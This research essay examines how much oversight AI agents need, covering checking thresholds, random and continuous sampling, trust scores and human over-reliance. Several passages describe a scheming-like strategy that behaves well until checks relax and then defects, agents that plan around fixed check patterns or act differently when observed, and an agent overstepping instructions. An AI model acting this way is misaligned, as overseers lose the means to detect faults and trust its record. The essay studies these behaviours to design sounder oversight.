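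Factories have used a similar rule for decades. In 1986, the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one, as Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes. Inspecting every piece is worth the cost only if the share of defective pieces is above that ratio. Deming's rule is the one described earlier with a detection rate of 100%. It also relies on the factory monitoring production in other ways, so that someone notices when the share of defects changes. A team that stops reading an agent's changes may have no other way to notice a shift in the agent's error rate.

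### Detection, harm and scarce reviewers

The detection rate is easy to overestimate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats human approval as a claim that needs evidence, such as how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends testing reviewers with proposals containing a material error, and blocking those proposals before they can do harm. If the team plants 50 faulty changes and reviewers catch 40, the detection rate is probably between 0.67 and 0.89, which puts the threshold between about 2.2% and 3.0%. The estimate of harm matters more because it can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which makes the threshold wrong by the same factor.

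The rule recommends less checking when checks are poor. If tired reviewers catch only 20% of bad changes, the threshold rises to 10%, and the test-suite changes go unread even though each carries an expected loss of $71. A nearly useless check is not worth $20, but skipping it does not make the changes safer. The team needs a better check or a less risky task for the agent.

A check that detects 80% of failures still leaves an expected loss of about $14,000 per change if 7.1% of changes fail and each failure causes $1 million of harm. The rule can therefore justify a check without justifying the choice to give the agent the task. For harms of this size, the only sensible option may be to deny the agent a permission or add an independent second check.

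The rule also depends on a reviewer being available whenever a check is worthwhile. The team can read only 100 of its 300 weekly changes, so it should start with those for which an hour of reading prevents the largest expected loss. If the potential harm and reading time are equal, checking a change to the payments code prevents almost four times as much expected loss as checking a change to the test suite.

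### Why the average estimate is not always enough

If losses simply add up, the rule can use the average estimate alone. An agent with 48 successes and no failures has an estimated failure rate of 2%, as does an agent with 979 successes and 19 failures. The team should expect two failures in 100 unread changes from either agent.

The agent with the short record is much more likely to have a very bad run. It has about a 1.6% chance of causing ten or more failures in those 100 changes, compared with about 0.01% for the agent with the long record, because 48 outcomes are too few to rule out that it is much worse than it looks. The company can ignore this difference if each failure costs $1,000, but if each costs $1 million and the company could survive two failures but not ten, it should check the agent with the short record much more.

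Irreversible harm is another reason for caution, because the team learns that the agent was worse than expected only by suffering a loss it can't undo. If a bad change is reversible, the team can merge it, watch what goes wrong and correct its estimate with little harm. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask for stricter control over actions such as deleting a database or sending an external email than over drafts that someone can discard.

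The average is also least dependable for rare failures, because it then depends heavily on the prior. If the overseer starts with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure instead of one of each, the number of clean outcomes needed to meet the $1 million threshold drops from about 40,000 to 20,000, even though the overseer has no new information about the agent.

A more cautious rule leaves work unread only when the overseer is 95% sure that the failure rate is below the threshold. By the calculation for spotless records, this takes 118 clean outcomes for the 2.5% threshold and about 120,000 for 1 in 40,000. The overseer still has to choose the confidence level, and a level above 95% makes sense when a mistake would be permanent.

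### Trusting as monitoring less

Some philosophers include reduced checking in the definition of trust. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, propose that trust comes in degrees, and that the more one party trusts another, the less it is disposed to monitor the other. They count monitoring as an investment, such as the hours a supervisor spends on a doctoral student each week. They build on the philosopher Annette Baier, who wrote that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits".

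Ferrario (2026) applies the idea to AI in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. On this account, reliance should first be appropriate, and trust then measures how efficient that reliance is, meaning how much the user gains relative to the monitoring they do. This avoids the question of whether an AI system can have goodwill towards anyone.

If trust is defined as reduced monitoring, an observer can measure it by counting checks, without knowing what the overseer believes. But a team may also leave changes unread because nobody has time. Loi and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the truster to expect a good result, but an observer can't infer that expectation from the number of checks. For an overseer, it is clearer to treat reduced monitoring as a kind of reliance.

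### A strategy that trusts and a strategy that exploits trust

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies when agents do better by monitoring less. In its model, two agents play an average of 50 rounds together, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns *T* and the cooperator earns *S*. In the harshest version, the prisoner's dilemma, *T* is above 1 and *S* is below 0. Checking what its partner did reduces an agent's earnings by ε.

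The trusting strategy begins by monitoring every round and copying the partner's last move. Once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the strategy cooperates by default and monitors only occasionally, with a 25% chance each round in the main analysis. If it catches a defection, it goes back to monitoring and copying for the rest of the game. The exploiting strategy cooperates until it has won this trust and then defects in every round.

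Let *r* be the number of rounds, θ the number of rounds before trust is established, and *m* the probability of a check in each later round. The average number of rounds in which the exploiter defects against a cooperating truster is:

N = (1 − (1 − m)^(r − θ)) / m

Perret and colleagues' payoff formulas can then be written as totals over the game:

- exploiter's total = θ(1 − ε) + N × T
- betrayed truster's total = θ(1 − ε) + N × S − ε(r − θ − N)

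The last term is the cost of monitoring every round after discovering the betrayal. Two trusting agents who meet each other each earn θ(1 − ε) + (r − θ)(1 − mε). The table works these out for 50 rounds, θ = 3 and ε = 0.25, with *T* = 1.5 and *S* = −0.5 as illustrative values:

| Chance of a check once trust is established | Each of two trusting agents | Exploiter | Truster it betrays |
|---|---|---|---|
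| 25% | 46.3 | 8.3 | −10.5 |
| 4% | 48.8 | 34.2 | −14.8 |
| 1% | 49.1 | 58.7 | −18.9 |

Two agents that monitor every round earn only 37.5 points each, so honest partners gain a lot by monitoring less. Most of that gain comes from the first reduction in checking. Cutting checks from 25% of rounds to 1% adds fewer than three points for an honest pair, but it raises the exploiter's total sevenfold. With these values, betrayal earns more points than cooperation once the chance of a check falls below about 2%.

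Perret and colleagues tested which strategies last by simulating evolution in a population of 100 agents that tend to copy whoever earns more. Besides the trusting and exploiting strategies, the population could include agents that always cooperate, always defect, or monitor and copy their partner every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was most common when monitoring had an intermediate cost. When its cost was very high, constant defection became most common, though trusting agents did not disappear. Adding the trusting and exploiting strategies raised overall cooperation at every monitoring cost they tried. Adding them made little difference in games with less temptation to defect, where agents that always cooperate do well without monitoring anyone.

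Occasional mistakes can favour trust. Two agents that copy each other's moves can retaliate for many rounds after one accidental defection, whereas a trusting agent overlooks accidents in moves it does not check. The trusting strategy remained fairly common even when agents made errors in 5% of their moves. But cutting the chance of a check from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation to defect is strongest.

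*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020), which used the earlier version of the model, found that trusting did best when the relationship lasted many rounds and each interaction was of intermediate importance. For interactions of high importance, this fits the checking rule, since a missed failure does more harm when the stakes are high.

Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy to scheming, in which an AI system appears aligned with human goals but pursues other goals once oversight relaxes. An AI vendor could follow the same strategy even if its model does not scheme, for example by supplying its best model during a customer's trial and a cheaper one after the customer stops checking. But the simulated population cannot show how common exploiters will be, because a deployed language model does not copy the strategies of models with higher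 payoffs. The comparison with AI is also limited because Perret and colleagues fix the threshold and the check rate in advance, assume that lost trust never returns, and give all agents the same abilities.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers as different kinds of player. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, while developers choose whether to pay for safety. In a simulation where the penalty for unsafe systems was smaller than the cost of safety, developers still built safe systems when checks were cheap. At a moderate cost, behaviour cycled as users stopped checking, developers built unsafe systems, and users started checking again. When checks were expensive, developers exploited users who did not check, until most users abandoned the technology. From the model as a whole, Bashir and colleagues conclude that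 lasting, widespread use of safe systems requires penalties larger than the cost of safety and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally.

### What random checks buy

An overseer who leaves most work unread can still check a random sample. If it checks each action with a probability of 5%, the average number of bad actions that pass before one is examined is:

(1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 19

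This is an average, and there is about an 8% chance that 50 bad actions in a row will pass unexamined. Detection is slower if the check can miss bad actions. If it detects 80% of those it examines, each bad action has a 4% chance of being caught, and an average of 24 get through before one is caught.

Finding a problem may be worth 24 failures at $1,000 each, or $24,000 in total, but at $1 million each they would cost $24 million. Random checks can measure how often an agent fails and can discourage a party that would lose something if caught, but they cannot prevent the first irreversible failure.

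The delay also depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose the team leaves 200 changes a week to random checks and reads 5% of them, about ten, at a cost of $200. If 2% of the changes are bad, reviewers will open a bad one about every five weeks. If 20% are bad, they will open about two a week. A small random sample therefore reveals a collapse in quality much sooner than a slight decline.

The work to check should be chosen at random after the agent has submitted it. An agent or vendor could learn to anticipate a fixed pattern, such as checking every twentieth change. Agents that can plan around checks pose further problems, especially when a model behaves differently when observed.

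### How a high score can freeze

Checks protect against failures and also supply the outcomes used to calculate the score. If the team stops reading test-suite changes once the score passes the threshold, the score stays the same however the agent behaves. A score that is too high may therefore never be corrected, whereas continued checks soon correct one that is too low.

A forgetting factor helps only if the team applies it at fixed time intervals, because a factor applied once per outcome never changes a record that receives no outcomes. If the team multiplies its counts by 0.95 every week, a record of 118 clean outcomes shrinks enough after 23 weeks without checks that the estimated failure rate rises above 2.5% and the rule requires checking again. This keeps checking from stopping permanently, but a serious fault may still go unnoticed for months.

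A better remedy is a floor, which is a randomly chosen share of the work that reviewers always check, whatever the score. Manufacturers have long combined a floor with a rule for returning to full inspection. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge in which an inspector examines every unit until a set number in a row are free of defects. The inspector then examines only a random fraction until finding a defect, and then goes back to examining every unit. This plan resembles Perret and colleagues' trusting strategy, except that the inspector can restore trust after losing it.

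The plan adjusts the amount of checking to the failure rate without anyone having to estimate that rate. Suppose the team requires *i* clean changes in a row and then checks a fraction *m*. If the agent's true success rate is *p* and checks catch every fault, the two phases have these average lengths:

- full checking lasts (1 − p^i) / ((1 − p) × p^i) changes
- sampling lasts 1 / (m × (1 − p)) changes

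With 50 clean changes required and a sampling rate of 5%, the long-run results are:

| True failure rate | Share of changes checked | Bad changes that go unread, per 1,000 submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 8% | 9 |
| 2% | 13% | 17 |
| 5% | 41% | 30 |
| 10% | 91% | 9 |

An agent that fails 10% of the time lets fewer bad changes through than one that fails 2% of the time, because it almost never leaves full checking. With these settings, the average number of bad changes that go unread never rises much above 30 per 1,000, whatever the failure rate. This limit may be fine for typos but not for lost customer data. It also holds only if the failure rate is steady, so an agent that behaves well until the sampling phase begins could exceed it.

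Industrial standards add conditions that suit AI systems. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, inspectors may start sampling only if all units have the same configuration and come from a stable process. They must resume full inspection if either condition fails, if production halts for more than three operating days, or if they find a single faulty unit. For a coding agent, a new model version or system prompt would count as a new configuration. The continuous sampling standard from ASTM, a standards organisation, also covers what to do when a second inspector finds a defect that the first one passed. An overseer needs similar instructions for when a human or AI reviewer has stopped paying attention.

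### Where to spend the extra checks

Beyond the floor, extra checks are most useful where they could change a decision. If the agent with 48 clean outcomes fails once, its estimated failure rate rises from 2.0% to 3.9%, above the 2.5% threshold. If the agent with 979 successes and 19 failures fails once more, its estimate rises only to 2.1%, so only the first agent's next check can change what the team does. An uncertain estimate is not worth refining for tasks where mistakes are trivial.

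Targeted checks distort the record unless the team corrects for them. Suppose reviewers check all 100 changes that look risky and find 10 bad ones. They also check a random 50 of the 1,000 ordinary changes and find 1 bad one. The raw failure rate is 11 in 150, or 7.3%. But each ordinary change they checked represents 20, so the estimated failure rate for all the agent's work is (10 + 20) / 1,100, or 2.7%. Keeping separate scores for risky and ordinary changes would be even better.

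A record can also improve because reviewers have become careless. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out rules for promoting an AI agent, one skill at a time, from drafts that need approval to independent work. The share of outputs that humans correct must be below a ceiling and lower than it was three review periods earlier. The agent must also pass any automated quality scoring, and a human must authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if corrections become too frequent or it faces unfamiliar inputs.

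Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting test cases to guard against careless review. Their rule, applied literally, would also prevent the promotion of an agent that has needed no corrections for a year, because its correction rate can't fall any further. Setting a ceiling on the correction rate, along with a minimum number of checked outcomes, would avoid this.

### Graduated autonomy in current guidance

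Graduated autonomy is now standard advice. Humans approve an agent's actions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive or reversible the action is, and relax the approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. The advice generally doesn't cover how many successes there should be before the requirements are relaxed, or how to test whether relaxing them was safe.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. It suggests that organisations set minimum standards of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a contained pilot into production. It also calls for repeated testing after deployment, because databases, tools and interfaces change, and an agent that was reliable when tested may become less reliable without anyone noticing.

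Tomašev and colleagues describe in more detail how a score could govern permissions. They distinguish an agent's reputation, which is its public, verifiable history, from the private threshold each delegator sets for a task. Two companies could therefore agree that an agent fails 2% of the time and still treat it differently. If a check costs $20 and has an 80% chance of detecting a failure, a company that would lose $1,000 per failure could rely on random checks, while one that would lose $1 million should check all the work or refuse to delegate.

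Tomašev and colleagues propose a scheme in which agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with little intervention. Agents can hold standing permissions for low-risk tasks, but access to critical systems lasts only as long as the task and may need human approval. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, an automatic circuit breaker withdraws its permissions, including any it has passed on to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They do not give numerical thresholds for any of these steps or test them in an experiment. The circuit breaker also depends on continued checking, because a score that is no longer updated cannot drop.

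Chatrath and colleagues do supply a test. Their method looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target, then tries that policy on cases that played no part in choosing it. The policy qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence range meets the target, so a good average on a few cases is not enough. Reliability here belongs to the agent and its reviewers together:

reliability = share accepted unread × success rate of that work + share reviewed × success rate after review

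A test of the method covered 16 AI systems and 750 audits of patient records, with an audit sent to a human when the system's stated confidence was low. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Two systems with almost the same score can need different amounts of checking, depending on how well their stated confidence identifies their mistakes.

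The result depends on how well the human reviewers perform, which an overseer may have to assume if no one has measured it. The overseer can use the method to find the weakest review performance at which a policy would still qualify, then plant errors to check whether the reviewers meet that level. The 76% target is also far below what a dangerous task requires.

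## Whether people's reliance follows the score

The reviewing team may know that about 74% of its agent's changes to the payments code are acceptable and still approve nearly all the changes. A correct score improves oversight only if it helps people accept good work and reject bad work.

### Modelling a person's trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use the beta distribution to predict how much a particular person will say they trust a robot. In the ordinary beta calculation, each outcome adds 1 to a count of successes or failures. Here a success adds *w_s* to a total α, a failure adds *w_f* to a total β, and the weights differ from person to person. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before seeing the robot work. At any point:

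predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose someone starts with α = 100 and β = 50, and has weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Their trust starts at 0.67. A success would raise it to 0.71, and a failure would lower it to 0.50. After 40 successes and 10 failures it stands at 0.62, and another failure lowers it only to 0.60. The model thus reproduces the findings of earlier experiments that failures usually affect trust more than successes do and that trust settles with experience.

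If the robot's success rate *r* stays constant, trust settles at:

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

With a weight of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, this person's trust settles at 0.78 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.48 for one that succeeds 70% of the time. A score that counts failures more heavily uses the same formula, but here the weights describe a person's habits instead of a designer's choice.

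Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones and looked for threats in the drones' images, helped by automatic alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They reported their trust after every trial. To predict one person's reports, Guo and Yang fitted the model to the other 38 people and used the spread of the fitted values as a prior. They then adjusted the model to that person's reports from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that.

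The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, which Guo and Yang had modified to use only the drones' record. With a report only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. The model did not fit some people well. Guo and Yang call them "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did, so a better record would probably do little to persuade them.

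The model assumes that the robot's ability is constant and that the person sees at once whether it succeeded. Neither assumption holds for a coding agent, because vendors replace models and bugs can take weeks to appear. A person whose trust has settled would also adjust slowly to a worse replacement, as a beta score without forgetting does. *TIP* (2023) extends this work to teams of several people and robots, and applies the idea from reputation systems that trust can spread from one person to another.

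### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest test of whether someone trusts a system too much or too little is to subtract its measured success rate from their trust rating. The person above, whose trust settles at 0.78 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, has a gap of −0.12 and so trusts it too little. But a rating of 0.78 may not mean that they expect 78 successes in 100 attempts, and they may rely on the robot more or less than the rating suggests.

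People's decisions to accept or reject outputs are better evidence. Over-reliance can be measured as the share of wrong outputs a person accepts, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs they reject. An overseer needs both figures, because the overall acceptance rate can be misleading. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Someone who accepts 80 answers at random and reverses the other 20 seems well calibrated, but gets only 68 right on average. Accepting everything would give 80. To do better than that, the person has to tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

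### A chatbot that compares trust with trustworthiness

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot system that estimates the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness at each step. The estimate of the user's trust uses subjective logic and depends mostly on whether the user accepted the last response, and less on the user's ratings. The estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a related method for combining conflicting evidence. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, the system displays a warning or a reassurance. It can also prompt the language model to correct or explain its answer.

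Fifteen people used the system for hiring, financial or legal tasks, across 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers, scored the evidence about its trustworthiness and chose when to issue the extra prompts. The study therefore tested whether the loop could run, but not whether software could detect bad answers or whether the interventions improved anyone's reliance. Ding and colleagues say the study cannot establish cause and effect.

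The trial did reveal several design problems. The system set its initial trustworthiness to 0.925, the model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Users' estimated trust began at 0.658 on average, so the system classed all 15 users as trusting too little before they had seen any answers. It tells such users that they can rely on it, which is bad advice if the benchmark is a poor guide to performance on the task. Ding and colleagues suggest starting from evidence about the kind of task at hand, which a trust score for that task would provide.

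The gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps, so most steps triggered a message. On their own, the warnings against over-trust left the user's estimated trust unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but largely because the observer counted each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, which raised the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness. The user's trust also rose in three of the six cases.

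### Showing people how reliable a system is

A more direct approach is to tell people how accurate a system is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports, from earlier work, that accuracy figures and explanations can increase reliance, while expressions of uncertainty can reduce it. It also cites evidence that people notice more readily whether a language model's answers are consistent than whether they are correct.

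An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it may lead people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. A confidence level for each answer can be more useful. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 30 as uncertain, of which 17 are wrong. Someone who checks those 30 can catch 17 of the 20 errors, while checking 30 at random would catch about six. This works only if the AI's stated confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong, and an AI might misreport its confidence.

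People also learn from experience, but they tend to start with a lot of trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how far people followed repeated advice from an assistant that was always right, right half the time or never right. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so it had little room to rise when the assistant was helpful. In one experiment, participants trusted advice from language models 83% of the time and from humans 65% of the time. A helpful track record also raised trust in the language models more than trust in the human advisers.

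The study concludes that even consistently false advice may sway people who do not promptly learn the right answers. Overseers often lack this prompt feedback on work they leave unchecked. A displayed track record could supply some of it, but track records influence people strongly, so an inflated one could do considerable harm.

People may also stop admitting that they don't know. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made people rely on the AI less and override it more often. If an employer rewards reviewers only for speed, they will therefore probably accept more bad work.

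*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates experiments on other aids, such as disclaimers, highlighted passages, hedged wording and descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. Some experiments measured how much people said they relied on the AI, and others measured whether they caught its errors. These measures can move in different directions, so an overseer should check separately whether an aid helps people accept right answers and whether it helps them reject wrong ones.

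### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who knows exactly how reliable an AI is can still misuse its advice. Suppose a human reviewer puts the odds that a code change is good at 4 to 1, mainly because the tests passed, and an AI reviewer gives the same odds. If the human had no view beforehand and the two judgments were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the AI relied on exactly the same evidence, its advice would add nothing and the probability would still be 80%.

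Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyse its effect on accuracy. In their model, a human and an AI each see some of the clues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Each party sums up its clues as a log-odds, which is the logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes, and a person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of:

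human's log-odds + trust × AI's log-odds

At a trust of 1, the person gives the AI's evidence full weight. Clues they share with the AI then count twice and their private clues count once, so the shared clues can outweigh private ones that point the other way. When λ is above one half, full trust in a weak enough AI makes the person less accurate.

But double counting alone does little harm. If a person is right 76.0% of the time alone, and an AI that shares 90% of their clues is right 67% of the time, Kong and colleagues' formula gives the pair an accuracy of 75.2%. Accuracy falls to 73.7% if the person gives the AI double weight and rises to 75.9% if they give it half weight. Trusting the AI somewhat too little can therefore protect a person who ignores overlap. With the same overlap and full trust, the AI's advice does harm unless the AI is right at least about 74% of the time.

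Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, a set of experiments in which people answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's response and answered again. They used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help, but people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, far below the level at which advice would do harm. The data also showed that people did not ignore overlap completely, though they may have partly ignored it.

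The results differed for the two AIs:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Change if a formula settles disagreements | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

The formula in the last row used the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question to choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. When the two disagreed, the formula chose GPT-4o's answer about 92% of the time, while people chose GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time. With Llama, people did better than the formula, probably because they could judge the AI's reasoning. Replacing a reviewer's judgment with a score can therefore discard useful information, especially when the AI is weak. Both models are far behind current ones, which may make errors that are harder to spot from their reasoning.

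These people gave AI advice too little weight, whereas the people who stopped saying "I don't know" gave it too much. Part of the reason may be that ChatBench participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. The quality of the advice matters too, since reluctance to change one's mind is harmful when the AI is usually right and useful when it is usually wrong.

### When everyone sees the same AI verdict

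Over-trust can do much more damage in a group. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, model people who take turns judging whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression of the story and sees the same AI verdict and all the earlier judgments. Over-trust could do similar damage among reviewers who see one AI's verdict on a change and then each other's votes.

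Suppose private impressions are right 70% of the time and everyone believes that the AI is right 85% of the time. The AI's verdict then outweighs any single impression, so the first person follows it whatever their own impression. The second person can't infer the first person's impression from that judgment, so they follow the AI too, as does everyone after them.

If people knew that the AI was right only 55% of the time, the first person would follow their own impression. If that impression agreed with the AI's verdict, everyone else would accept the verdict too. But if the first two people both disagreed with the AI, their judgments would outweigh its verdict, and later people would follow them instead. When the AI was wrong, the group would correct it about 62% of the time.

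In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a group that judged this weak AI correctly was right about 77% of the time. With no AI, the group would be right 70% to 75% of the time, depending on how people break ties. A group that over-trusted the AI was right only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, because its members disregarded their own knowledge.

Once the AI is right more than about 85% of the time, though, a group that always follows it does better than a group with the same private impressions that weighs the AI's verdict against them. A group that under-trusts a strong AI wastes its information but does no worse than it would without the AI.

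Lu and colleagues compared the model with 480 sequences of judgments from an earlier experiment. In each sequence, 11 people assessed a news item in turn. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's own impressions only about 51.5%. People who saw the AI's verdict after forming an impression gave it about half the weight of that impression, though its accuracy justified far more. But a group of about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, enough to follow it immediately. The average person gave the AI as much weight as about 3.5 earlier judgments when its verdict came after their own impression, and about 6 when it came first.

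The result also affects pooled reports, because fifty approvals from reviewers who had all seen the same AI verdict may contain little more evidence than the verdict itself. An overseer can limit this by recording each reviewer's judgment before showing them the AI's verdict or anyone else's vote. In the simulations, giving each person a separate AI prediction raised the accuracy of a mixed group with a weak AI from 77% to 88%. The full gain depends on the predictions erring independently, which is unlikely because language models share many mistakes.

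### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how reliance changes over months of real work. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

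That would be a sensible change if the agent's performance justified it, and some evidence suggests it did. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But people who found the agent unreliable probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, so the figures may partly reflect who stayed. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but users also interrupted because the agent was slow or because they had received enough help. The technology news site The Decoder interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

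People may be checking the actions that are easy to check rather than the riskiest ones. On Anthropic's public API, a human was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer.

Approval prompts give more reason to suspect fatigue. Users accepted 93% of them according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by the company's later count. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than prompts, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

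An experiment provides better evidence because the experimenters knew the right answer. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission prompt during each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was arguing for that classifier, and testers in an artificial environment risked less than developers working on their own code. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

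The decline from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but a person updating a trust score would also become less watchful after 50 harmless prompts. The checking rule helps to separate the two explanations. Starting from a uniform prior, 50 harmless prompts leave an estimated 1.9% chance that the next one is dangerous. Reading a command is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 8,000, if reading it costs 10 cents of a developer's time, a dangerous command would cause $1,000 of damage, and a careful reader would catch 80% of dangerous commands. The estimated 1.9% is far above that threshold, so 50 harmless prompts don't justify approving the next one without reading it.

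Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation either, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Many testers may never have read the prompts closely, or may not have recognised the danger. A team can investigate by planting harmless copies of dangerous commands, alongside trivial faults, at different points in its reviewers' sessions. Calibrated reviewers will let more trivial faults through as the agent's record improves but keep catching the dangerous commands. If reviewers miss more of both as the session goes on, the team should reduce the number of prompts, since a better score display would not help people who have stopped reading.

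## Scoring a new model that has no record

When a vendor replaces the model behind the reviewing team's agent, the team closes the old record and has to score a system with no recorded outcomes. Researchers call this the cold start problem. The beta formula with a uniform prior gives every new system a score of 0.5, which is probably too low for a new version of a good commercial model and far too high for an agent built to steal passwords.

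A high starting score also gives owners a reason to shed an agent's bad record by registering it again under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Suppose a marketplace gives every new coding agent 0.90. An agent with 70 good outcomes and 30 bad ones scores 0.70, so its owner can raise its score to 0.90 by re-registering it. A low starting score removes this incentive, but overseers then pass over good newcomers or check them more than necessary.

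SPORAS, an early rating system for online communities, started all newcomers at the lowest possible score. In *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) note that bad members therefore gain nothing by rejoining under a new name, but that honest newcomers suffer and may decide not to join.

### Why honest newcomers pay for cheats

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a community could avoid this loss. In their model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs each round. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Players can see everything a partner has done under its current name, but anyone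 can take a new name for free.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had broken the rules in the previous round, and cheating would not be worthwhile. But when players can change names freely, a cheater can take the extra point and return as a newcomer. The community could threaten to stop cooperating for good after any defection, but a single malicious player or honest mistake would end all cooperation.

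A sturdier convention makes newcomers pay dues. In a share *q* of rounds, veterans defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. A veteran who cheats gains 1 point now but, with probability 1 − α, is still playing in the next round and has to return as a newcomer. In a round with dues, being a newcomer costs the cheat 2 points against a veteran, or 1 point against another newcomer, whom the cheat could otherwise have exploited. Since newcomers make up about a fraction α of the population, cheating stops paying when:

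q × (1 − α) × (2 − α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players leave each round, *q* has to be at least 0.58. The dues waste value because the newcomer loses 2 points and the veteran gains only 1. With *q* at its minimum, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to:

1 − α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, that is 0.947, a loss of about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable convention does appreciably better when the population is large, fewer than 30% of players leave each round, and players occasionally make mistakes. Veterans must do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to start again as a newcomer, and a transfer from newcomers to veterans is the least wasteful way to create that gap.

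An entry fee for each name would let players trust newcomers immediately, but a fee that deters rich cheats can exclude poor honest players. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, some players care a hundred times less about money than others. If a tenth of the players leave each round, a fee that deters a rich player has to be worth at least 111 points to a poor one, who can expect to earn only 10 points before leaving.

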